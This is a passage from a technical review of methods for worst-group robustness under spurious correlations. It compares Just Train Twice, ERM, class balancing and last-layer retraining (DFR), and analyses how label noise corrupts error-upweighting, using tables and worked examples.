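Unsupervised logit adjustment did far better, but Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute its gain here to self-supervised pretraining rather than to the correction for bias. The pretrained network had learned from the images without shape labels, so its initial features were less tied to the familiar pairs of shape and colour. The plain logit correction, without this pretraining, beat ERM only when five of the six colours were present.

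### Why the data alone can't settle which feature is spurious

Even when every combination is present and the early errors are clear, a developer may be correcting the wrong feature, as Pezeshki and colleagues' two coloured-digit tasks showed. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is general, since inputs and labels alone can't identify the features whose link to the label will hold elsewhere. They show that for any dataset of inputs and labels drawn from several environments, a different process with different stable features could have produced exactly the same data.

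Their example has two cues, which can be thought of as a digit's shape and colour. In 10,000 examples, the cues agree with the label as follows.

| | Colour matches the label | Colour conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Shape conflicts | 2,125 | 375 |

Shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different histories give these counts:

- In the first, the shape determines the label, with 25% of labels flipped at random. Someone then coloured the digits to match the label, 80% of the time at one site and 90% at another.
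- In the second, the colour determines the label, with 15% of labels flipped. The shapes were then chosen to match the label, 80% of the time at one site and 70% at the other.

The pooled data is identical, so any training method will produce the same model in both cases, apart from random variation. If the first model follows colour, its errors are the 1,500 examples in the right-hand column. After they are upweighted by 8,500 / 1,500, or about 5.7, colour is right half the time and shape is right 75% of the time, so the final model follows shape.

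Suppose that at a new site the spurious cue matches the label only 10% of the time. In the first history, the spurious cue is colour, and the correction raises accuracy from 10% to 75%. In the second, the spurious cue is shape, and the same correction lowers accuracy from 85% to 10%.

Lin, Tan and colleagues ran this test with real digits. Only invariant risk minimization, which needs known environments, used each example's site.

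| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with sites | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL, which infers the environments from a first model, succeeded on one task and failed badly on the other, while ERM did the opposite. Methods that rely on a first model work only if the easier feature is the spurious one, which cannot be confirmed from the pooled data.

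Knowing the sites resolves the example because it shows which feature's link to the label varies between them. In the first history, colour matches the label 80% of the time at one site and 90% at the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time at both sites. In the second, colour matches the label 85% of the time at both sites and shape varies. Lin, Tan and colleagues suggest that other records, such as the time or place of collection, can also help if they contain enough information about what differs between environments.

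### Warning signs and checks

Some of these problems leave traces that a developer can see without group labels. Others leave none in the first model's errors.

| Problem | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Features learned together | Training accuracy rises steadily, with no pause near the suspected majority share | Label a sample of errors and correct predictions |
| Too few errors | Training accuracy near 100%, or an error set that shrinks to a few examples | Use predictions on held-out data |
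| Hard majority examples | Many errors show small, blurred or ambiguous objects | Compare errors with correct predictions of similar difficulty |
| Several attributes | Error sets from different epochs have different themes | Measure accuracy for each attribute separately |
| Weak signal | Often none | Add the suspected feature to examples of another class |
| Missing combination | An empty cell in a table of labels and attributes | Search for examples, or collect them |
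| Core feature mistaken for spurious | None in the pooled data | Compare sites, dates or sources |

In the parity experiments, training accuracy pauses because a network that uses only the shortcut stays at an accuracy equal to the majority group's share of the data until it starts to learn the core feature. Wrong labels can cause a similar pause, so a pause is a reason to inspect the errors but does not prove that the network is using a shortcut.

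When the developer suspects a particular attribute, the most direct check is to label it in a small sample of errors and correct predictions. On Waterbirds, 100 random images from Just Train Twice's error set would include about 46 minority images, while 100 from outside it would include about three. Comparing within each class is best, because an error set made up mostly of one class can look informative when it only reflects class frequency. The check is much weaker for very small groups. On MultiNLI, 100 errors would contain about two pairs from the worst group and 100 correct predictions would contain fewer than one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

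For weak signals, a developer can use the test that Mulchandani and Kim used for the line. The developer adds glasses to photographs of women, or a negation word to sentences whose meaning it does not change, and counts how many predictions switch. This directly measures reliance on the cue. The test needs class labels but no group labels, and it works even if the training data has no examples like the edited ones. The edit must not change the correct answer or add visible artefacts that could switch the prediction for another reason.

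A combination of class and attribute value that is absent from a small sample may still exist in the full dataset. If 300 random examples of a class include none with a given attribute value, that value's true share of the class is probably below 1%, but a large dataset could still contain hundreds of such examples. Searching the rest of the data for them takes less work than collecting new ones, and upweighting can work once they are found.

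All of these checks are easier when someone already suspects the shortcut. Heat maps and similar explanations of a model's predictions do not reliably replace that knowledge. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that they can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue if the developer knows what to look for. Even when the participants in its human study knew about the cue in advance, only one type of explanation, based on named concepts, was effective.

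The choice of method should also depend on which of these problems is likely. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another, and they advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. That may be Waterbirds if the data has one common and obvious shortcut. If the data has two shortcuts, it would be UrbanCars, where Just Train Twice did badly.

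Before upweighting, a developer with data from several hospitals, years or websites can tabulate how often each suspected cue matches the label in each source. A cue is a reasonable candidate for correction if its link to the label varies between sources. If the link is the same in every source, the table gives no reason to remove the cue, and the developer has to decide based on what people who know the task expect to change after deployment.

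## When the errors are mislabelled examples

Two Waterbirds images with a forest background and the label "waterbird" might differ only in the bird, with one showing a gull and the other a mislabelled woodpecker. A first model that uses only the background ignores this difference and predicts "landbird" for both with equal confidence, so both enter the error set with the same loss.

### How quickly wrong labels fill the error set

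Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples in two equal classes, 500 of them minority examples, and the first model follows the spurious attribute exactly. Suppose also that 5% of the labels are flipped at random. Of the 9,500 majority examples, 475 get a label that contradicts the attribute, so they enter the error set. Of the 500 minority examples, 475 keep their correct label and enter it too. The other 25 get a wrong label that matches the attribute, so they stay out. Half of the 950 examples in the error set are therefore mislabelled majority examples.

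With $\eta$ for the share of labels flipped and $m$ for the minority share, the mislabelled share of the error set is

$$\frac{\eta(1-m)}{\eta(1-m) + (1-\eta)m}$$

which is one half whenever $\eta = m$. The smaller the minority, the less noise it takes.

| Labels flipped | Minority examples in the error set | Mislabelled majority examples | Mislabelled share | Critical upweight factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
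| 1% | 495 | 95 | 16% | 99 |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% | 19 |
| 10% | 450 | 950 | 68% | 9 |
| 20% | 400 | 1,900 | 83% | 4 |

The last column follows from the effect of upweighting on the majority. At 5% noise, 9,025 majority examples are labelled correctly and count once, while 475 are labelled incorrectly and count $\lambda$ times. Above $\lambda = 19$ the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones, and a final model that can't memorize individual examples does best by giving the wrong answer on majority examples. The critical value of $\lambda$ is $(1-\eta)/\eta$, whatever the size of the minority. Just Train Twice used a factor of 100 on Waterbirds, which exceeds the critical value even at a noise rate of 1%.

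Enrichment can be high even when many of the errors are mislabelled examples. At 5% noise, minority examples make up half of the error set and 5% of the data, so enrichment is 10.

The smallest group can fare much worse than the minority as a whole. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped, about 350 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", compared with about 50 waterbirds on land that were still labelled correctly.

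### The older lesson from boosting

Researchers noticed in the 1990s that AdaBoost, which repeatedly upweights its own mistakes, often did badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that its weights grow exponentially, so it puts too much weight on mislabelled examples. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that weights that grow more slowly don't solve the problem.

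Their result covers boosting methods that choose the votes $\alpha_j$ of the base classifiers $h_j$ to minimize

$$\sum_i \phi\Big(y_i \sum_j \alpha_j h_j(x_i)\Big), \qquad y_i \in \{-1, 1\}$$

where $\phi$ is convex, never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at 0, and approaches 0 for large arguments. For every such $\phi$ and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a dataset that some weighted vote classifies perfectly, with a margin to spare, but on which the method gets half of the examples wrong if it trains on randomly flipped labels. Stopping early doesn't help, and with a limit on the total size of the votes the error can still come arbitrarily close to one half.

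The dataset has only four examples, all with the true label +1, and two base classifiers that simply output the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. Take the logistic loss $\phi(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$ and 10% noise, and set the dataset's margin parameter to 0.01. The loss is then lowest at votes of about 2.3 and 18.8, which give these scores:

| Example | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.32 | Right |
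| (0.01, 0.05) | 0.96 | Right |
| (0.01, −0.01), included twice | −0.16 | Wrong |

Using $x_1$ alone would classify all four correctly. But a vote of 2.3 on $x_1$ gives the three small examples scores close to zero, and raising those scores to 2.2, the ideal value at this noise level, would take a vote of 220. A flipped copy of (1, 0) would then have a loss of 220. Using $x_2$ gives a lower loss, although it helps only one small example and hurts the other two.

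The theorem shows that a bad dataset exists for each loss and noise rate, not that typical data is bad. It covers the logistic loss and AdaBoost's exponential loss, but not the hinge loss, as Long and Servedio (2021) note in *The perils of being unhinged*. That paper also examines the loss $1 - z$, which other researchers had proved robust to random label noise. This loss gives misclassified examples no extra weight, and on one simple dataset it leads to a classifier that gets half the examples wrong even without noise.

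The result also depends on the classifier being a weighted vote. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, boosted decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers with the same kinds of loss and recovered the correct labels on the same data at any noise level. Neural networks are not weighted votes over fixed classifiers, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to Just Train Twice. The theorem's setting is closer to last-layer retraining, which fits a linear classifier to fixed features.

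### Two-stage methods with noisy labels

In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Lee and colleagues (2022) flipped training labels at random in Waterbirds and CelebA. They cite estimates that up to 40% of labels in human-annotated image datasets can be wrong, so the rates they tested are not extreme. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and END is their own method.

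| Benchmark | Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
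| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

At 10% noise, Just Train Twice was worse than ERM on Waterbirds. At 20%, its average accuracy was 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the final model had learned to give the wrong answer on most images. The critical factor predicts this collapse, but it also predicts one at 10% noise, where average accuracy was still 67.0%. Real training therefore tolerates somewhat more label noise than the calculation implies.

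Most of this evidence comes from labels that were flipped deliberately, but Oh and colleagues also used naturally noisy measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On one dataset, repeating the examples with the highest loss raised the worst group's squared error from 0.86 to 1.20, although results varied considerably between runs.

In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) tested two methods that retrain only the last layer. RAD trains a heavily penalized linear classifier on the network's features, upweights that classifier's errors and fits a new last layer to all the data. SELF retrains the last layer on only the network's highest-loss errors, balanced by class. Stromberg and colleagues propose label spreading as the remedy. The last method in the table uses the true attributes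 to upweight groups, with the same noisy class labels.

| Benchmark | Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds | SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Waterbirds | RAD with label spreading | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | True attributes | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
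| CelebA | SELF | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| CelebA | RAD with label spreading | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| CelebA | True attributes | 86.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 82.1% |

Training with the true attributes lost only 5 to 7 points at 30% noise, so most of the damage to the other methods comes from using errors to choose the examples, not from training on noisy labels. SELF is especially vulnerable because it discards the correctly labelled majority examples. In the worked example, a rule that always contradicts the attribute would fit every example in the error set, while the core feature would fit only half of them at 5% noise.

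Testing only large upweight factors probably made RAD's collapse worse. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Stromberg and colleagues tried 5, 10, 25 and 50. The smallest of these is below the critical value of 9 at 10% noise, but above the critical values of 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%, the noise rates at which accuracy collapsed. On CivilComments, where they also tried 1 and 3, RAD still reached 77.5% at 20% noise, though it fell to 54.4% at 30%. A search on data that may be noisy should include small factors.

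Mislabelled examples still end up in the error set when the first model is robust to noise, because the model ignores the wrong labels and its predictions disagree with them. When Stromberg and colleagues trained RAD's first model with a noise-robust loss, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% at 10% noise but 46.5% at 20%.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Removing outliers.** Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, changed one step of Just Train Twice. Before upweighting, they measure how far each example's representation $x$ is from the average of its class,

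$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} (x - \mu_y)}$$

where $\mu_y$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the mean and covariance of class $y$. Misclassified examples that are too far away then count only once.

On MultiNLI, the filter raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 77.3%. On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, worst-group accuracy barely changed (50.5% and 50.2%), though average accuracy rose by 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues inspected 100 outliers from each dataset and found 24 annotation errors on FEVER and 10 on MultiNLI, compared with 1 and 4 among 100 other examples from each. Outliers are more likely to be mislabelled, but most are not. On FEVER the filter mainly removed supported claims, the class that contains the worst group, which may be why that group didn't improve. The cutoff is also another setting to tune with group labels.

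**Discarding the highest losses.** *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) modifies worst-case objectives such as CVaR, which trains on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. DORO first drops the fraction $\epsilon$ with the very highest losses. In a batch of 1,000 with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it drops the top 10 examples and trains on the next 99, which are 10% of the remaining 990.

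Dropping the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest loss raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA and from 63.9% to 68.0% on CivilComments, with 16 groups on each dataset. But $\epsilon$ is hard to choose. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked at $\epsilon = 0.005$ and fell at larger values. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data, so dropping the top 1% could remove all of them. Zhai and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ with group-labelled validation data and found no satisfactory way to choose models without it.

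*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean. Researchers are still working on the combination of small groups and outliers, for example in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026).

END upweights the examples on which the first model's prediction is least certain, rather than those it gets wrong. This uncertainty doesn't depend on the example's own label, provided the model hasn't memorized it. A mislabelled woodpecker in a forest gets a confident prediction, so it isn't upweighted. A gull in a forest is upweighted because its conflicting cues make the prediction uncertain. For an idealized linear model, Oh and colleagues prove that highly uncertain examples are no more likely than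 others to be mislabelled, whereas high-loss examples are.

END needs a first model that has learned something about the bird, because a model that used only the background would be equally confident about the gull. To prevent memorization and overconfidence, Oh and colleagues use a noise-robust loss, penalize confident predictions and average several versions of the network. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, minority examples made up to 30% of the selected examples, compared with 5% of the data.

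Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before looking for the first model's errors. They find each example's $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's representation and replace its label with the majority vote. If all the neighbours share the example's true class and each neighbour's label independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about 6% of the time with 5 neighbours and 0.1% of the time with 21.

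The vote can also erase a minority example's correct label if its nearest neighbours belong to the other class. Stromberg and colleagues suspect that this happens on Colored MNIST, where classes form several separate clusters, and they use fewer neighbours there. They set $k$ to 1 when there is no noise, so their results don't show how much spreading labels harms accuracy on clean data. They also took the representations from networks trained on clean labels and tuned $k$ on clean data with group labels, neither of which is available to a developer whose whole dataset is noisy. Their experiments flip labels at random, which also favours the method, because real annotators tend to confuse similar examples, so neighbours may share the same wrong label.

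### Removing noise can remove the minority

Methods for noisy labels often assume the opposite, that low-loss examples are correctly labelled. Co-Teaching, for example, trains two networks, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to train on.

In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) tested Co-Teaching on ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images in eight diagnostic classes, the largest about 54 times the size of the smallest. They changed 40% of the labels to those of similar-looking conditions and trained a small classifier on features from a fixed network. Co-Teaching was 68.1% accurate overall but detected none of the cases in three rare classes: squamous cell carcinoma (a cancer), dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. Ordinary training detected 53%, 50% and 72% of them, respectively. Averaged equally over the eight classes, accuracy was 35.1% for Co-Teaching and 53.6% for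 ordinary training.

According to Li and Wang, the collapse happens because common classes dominate the low-loss examples and the label changes further raise the losses of particular rare classes, so a single ranking over all classes excludes those rare classes from training. The pattern held with three feature networks. But Co-Teaching did better than ordinary training when the label flips were uniformly random, and it reached 94.1% on a more balanced set of blood-cell images even with the similar-class noise.

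They recommend keeping examples whose label matches a simple classifier's prediction, which raised class-averaged accuracy on ISIC2019 to 56.7%. This rule works for rare classes the classifier can recognize, but it keeps exactly the examples that Just Train Twice would leave out of its error set. In the worked example with 5% noise, the rule would discard all 475 correctly labelled minority examples and keep the 25 mislabelled ones.

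A person can often tell a wrong label from a minority example by looking at the example. Just Train Twice's error set on Waterbirds has about 257 images, few enough to check by hand. For a larger error set, a developer can check a random sample and multiply the share of wrong labels by the size of the set. Dividing this estimated number of wrong labels by the size of the training set gives a rough lower bound on the noise rate, and therefore an upper limit on the critical upweight factor.

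## Judging the gain against simpler methods

A developer who labels a validation set by group to tune Just Train Twice (JTT) could instead use the labelled examples to pick the best of many ordinary ERM models or to train the last layer of a network. JTT is worth its extra work only if it does better than these alternatives.

### ERM tuned with the same labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues list two ERM models next to JTT. The first is Liu and colleagues' baseline, and the second was chosen by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

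| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, Liu and colleagues' baseline | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) |
| ERM, tuned with group labels | 86.7% (97.6%) | 77.8% (93.1%) |
| JTT | 86.0% (93.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) |

JTT's worst-group accuracy is 13 points higher than the first ERM model's on Waterbirds and 34 points higher on CelebA. Compared with the second ERM model, its worst-group accuracy is 0.7 points lower on Waterbirds and 3.3 points higher on CelebA, and its average accuracy is four to five points lower on both datasets.

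Tsirigotis and colleagues credit the tuned ERM figures to the workshop paper by Bardenhagen and colleagues, whose own method for tuning without group labels is eight points worse than tuned ERM on Waterbirds. Yet in a poster on the work, *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang (2021) describe the method as significantly better than its ERM baseline. Both can be true if the poster's baseline was tuned without group labels and the 86.7% model was tuned with them.

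The rerun by Idrissi and colleagues is stronger evidence because it gave JTT and ERM the same number of trials. JTT matched ERM on Waterbirds and scored lower on CelebA.

### Why ERM baselines differ so much

Some papers use much weaker ERM models. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA for a model trained and chosen without group labels. Yang and colleagues report 69.1% and 57.6% for models chosen by worst-class accuracy.

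The selection rule explains part of the spread, since ERM does much worse on the worst group when developers tune it for average accuracy. But Liu and colleagues also chose their baseline by worst-group accuracy, so the range of candidate models must matter too. They tried only three combinations of settings on each image dataset. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 and could also stop at any epoch, which gave them up to 18,000 candidates on Waterbirds, where each run lasted up to 360 epochs.

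Regularization also matters. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, ERM lost 9.4 points on average. Their five best ERM settings on CelebA all used a fairly strong penalty and batches of 128 images, and training stopped after an average of about 37 of 60 epochs. A strong penalty alone isn't enough, though, since it made Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model slightly worse on CelebA.

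The choice of baseline still affects the size of the gains reported in recent papers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* takes its ERM figures, 69.1% on Waterbirds and 62.6% on CelebA, from Yang and colleagues. Its method, which uses group labels in training, scores 22 and 29 points higher. The gains would be about 6 and 12 points if measured against Idrissi and colleagues' ERM models.

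### Balancing the classes

Class balancing draws training examples so that each class appears equally often in a batch. It needs only class labels and a single training run, and it adds no hyperparameters. Idrissi and colleagues compared it with ERM and JTT, tuning all three with group labels.

| Benchmark | Rarest class | ERM | JTT | Class-balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 11.3% of examples | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
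| CelebA | 14.9% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| Waterbirds | 23.2% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| MultiNLI | 33.3% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Mean | | 73.5% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The gain over ERM is larger where class sizes are more unequal. It is 6.2 points on CivilComments and 3.2 on CelebA, but only 0.4 on MultiNLI, whose three classes are already the same size. CivilComments is also the only dataset where JTT clearly beat ERM, and its error set there is nearly the same as the toxic class.

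Class balancing leaves the correlation within each class unchanged. On Waterbirds, it raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% of the examples, but the background still matches the bird in 95% of them. On CelebA, it raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the examples, but men are still 5.7% of the blond people. Where class balancing matches JTT, much of JTT's benefit probably also comes from upweighting the rare class.

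The results don't establish that class balancing is better than JTT. The 7-point gap on CelebA is smaller than JTT's standard deviation there, and Idrissi and colleagues found no significant differences among these three methods on any dataset. Class balancing can also be sensitive to its settings. On CivilComments, its five best combinations ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%.

How a developer balances the classes matters too. Cutting the larger classes down to the size of the smallest gave 51.2% on CivilComments, ten points below ERM. This cutting discards 87% of the harmless comments, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it can remove most of a small group by chance.

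### Training the last layer on the labelled examples

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a developer with group-labelled data should train on it instead of only tuning with it. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set.
2. From the group-labelled validation set, take the whole smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group.
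3. Discard the network's last layer and train a new one on this balanced set, leaving the rest of the network fixed.
4. Repeat step 3 with ten different random samples and average the resulting weights.

The balanced set has 4 × 133 = 532 images on Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 on CelebA, fewer than the 2,048 features the last layer takes as input. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore use a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. The penalty's strength is the only hyperparameter of the second stage. They choose it by holding back half of the validation data, then train on all the validation data.

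DFR can work only if the network has already learned the core feature. To check whether networks learn it, Kirichenko and colleagues trained them on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
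| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any minority images could recognize the birds nearly as well as one trained on birds alone. It did badly on ordinary images because the background also influenced its predictions.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that each of the network's class scores is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a waterbird on land gets +2 towards "waterbird" from the bird and −3 from the forest. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". In the balanced set, the background is unrelated to the label, so it doesn't help the new layer predict the label, and the penalty pushes the weights on background features towards zero. If this shrinks the background's contribution to −0.5, the total becomes +1.5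 and the network correctly predicts "waterbird".

The next table compares DFR with Liu and colleagues' results for JTT. Both methods use group labels only on the validation set.

| Benchmark | JTT, worst group (average) | DFR, worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% (93.3%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% (78.6%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
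| CivilComments | 69.3% (91.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

DFR has higher worst-group accuracy on all four datasets and higher average accuracy on three. On Waterbirds it benefits from the balanced validation set, so CelebA is a fairer test. DFR still leads by 7 points on CelebA.

Retraining the last layer can't supply a feature that the network barely represents. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. On images whose texture and shape point to different classes, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

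### Getting by with fewer group labels

DFR balances classes as well as groups, because a set with equal groups also has equal classes. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) separates the two effects. Last-layer retraining with balanced classes but unbalanced groups reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets. Without class balancing, it reached 76%. Most of DFR's benefit therefore doesn't require group labels in training.

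The results behind that average differ widely between datasets. Yang and colleagues ran DFR without group labels, balancing only the classes, and it reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 73.7% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues used group labels, and their results were 4 points higher on Waterbirds and 15 points higher on CelebA. The labels add little on Waterbirds, probably because the backgrounds in its validation set are balanced.

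SELF, from the same 2023 paper, retrains the last layer on examples such as the network's errors. It uses group labels only to choose settings, and it still worked well with 1% of them. On Waterbirds, 1% of the validation set is about 12 images, of which one or two would show a waterbird on land. That is too few to measure worst-group accuracy, so SELF probably worked well because most of the settings tried were good enough.

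### Reruns on other datasets

Yang and colleagues' benchmark of 20 algorithms includes JTT. They tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset, then trained models with the best setting using three random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy for models trained and chosen without any group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert (X-rays) | Mean of 12 datasets |
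|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% | 13.7% | 52.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 66.8% | 61.0% | 74.3% | 64.3% |
| DFR, balancing classes only | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 66.2% |

JTT's mean is only 0.2 points above ERM's, and CheXpert accounts for all of that. On the other 11 datasets, JTT averages 1.5 points below ERM. Class-balanced sampling does even better than JTT on CheXpert, which suggests that JTT's gain there also came from giving the rare class more weight.

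The main table may report a measure other than worst-group accuracy for two of the 12 datasets. It lists ERM at 80.4% on clinical notes and 50.1% on X-rays from several sites, while the appendix lists worst-group accuracies of 18.7% and 0%. Without these two datasets, JTT averages 0.9 points below ERM, and class-balanced sampling averages 4.6 points above it.

Even with group labels for tuning, JTT did not consistently beat ERM in Yang and colleagues' results. It led by 1.0 point on MetaShift and 2.4 points on NICO++, a collection of everyday photographs, but trailed by 0.5 points on ImageNetBG and 1.6 points on MIMIC-CXR, another set of X-rays.

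*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) ran JTT on text from two sources. In the training data, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. Both classes were the same size, so upweighting a rare class could not help. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three tasks, was 57% for both ERM and Learning from Failure, 58% for JTT and 60% for DFR. Sampling that removed the link between source and label reached 64% to 65%, but it requires knowing the source of every training example.

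Many other recent comparisons provide no new evidence about JTT. Garg and colleagues, for example, took its Waterbirds and CelebA results from earlier papers.

It is also unclear how these results carry over to large pretrained models, since even the embedding-regularization paper from late 2025 uses ResNet-50 and BERT. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy. A stronger pretrained network may therefore leave fewer errors for a second stage to correct. Testing this would require running ERM, DFR and JTT on the same large model.

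The benchmarks themselves are open to doubt. Bell and colleagues warn that results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In the table above, DFR leads by a wide margin on Waterbirds but falls below ERM on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether the four standard datasets represent a real problem. A network trained on only 224 Waterbirds images, 56 from each group, reached 89.1% on the worst group, better than JTT. Either the task is too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining 4,571 training images.

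### What the gain costs

The loss in average accuracy can mean many more mistakes. Among 10,000 people with the same mix of groups as the CelebA training set, about 85 would be blond men. JTT would classify about 29 more of them correctly than Liu and colleagues' ERM baseline, but would make about 760 more mistakes overall. Compared with the tuned ERM model, JTT would classify about three more blond men correctly and make about 510 more mistakes overall. These figures assume that blond men are the worst group for all three models. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, but much of the loss is avoidable, since DFR has higher worst-group and average accuracy than JTT on CelebA.

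The loss can be more serious in medicine. In Yang and colleagues' appendix, JTT raised worst-group accuracy at predicting deaths from clinical notes from 18.7% to 65.9%, but average accuracy fell from 91.1% to 71.3%. Precision on the harder class, presumably deaths, fell from 63% to 23%. If that class is deaths, more than three in four of the patients predicted to die survived.

JTT also takes longer to train. Idrissi and colleagues measured 74 minutes per epoch for JTT and 39 for both ERM and class balancing, averaged over the four datasets. A search over 50 JTT settings therefore takes about as long as one over 95 ERM settings, and JTT has six hyperparameters to tune instead of four. Large upweight factors lengthen training further. DFR can store the network's features once and reuse them, so Kirichenko and colleagues could retrain the last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on one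 GPU.

### Which method suits which label budget

Without group labels, worst-class accuracy is a reasonable way to choose when to stop training. Across six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that stopping by worst-class accuracy lost an average of 1.8 points of worst-group accuracy compared with the best possible stopping point, while stopping by overall accuracy lost 15.0. On CelebA, the losses were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

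If group labels are available and the smallest group has enough examples to train on, DFR is the natural first choice. The table below uses a rough threshold of 100 examples, based on the 133 and 182 available in Waterbirds and CelebA. The labels also need to be accurate, because *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations* found that noisy labels hurt last-layer retraining.

JTT fits best where a developer may use group labels for tuning but not for training. Even there, Automatic Feature Reweighting needs much less compute and did about as well or better on most benchmarks. The accuracy figures given are for the method to try first, and they come from different papers.

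| Group labels available | Try first | Then compare with | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds / CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Last-layer retraining with balanced classes | XRM with group DRO | 89.0% / 73.7% |
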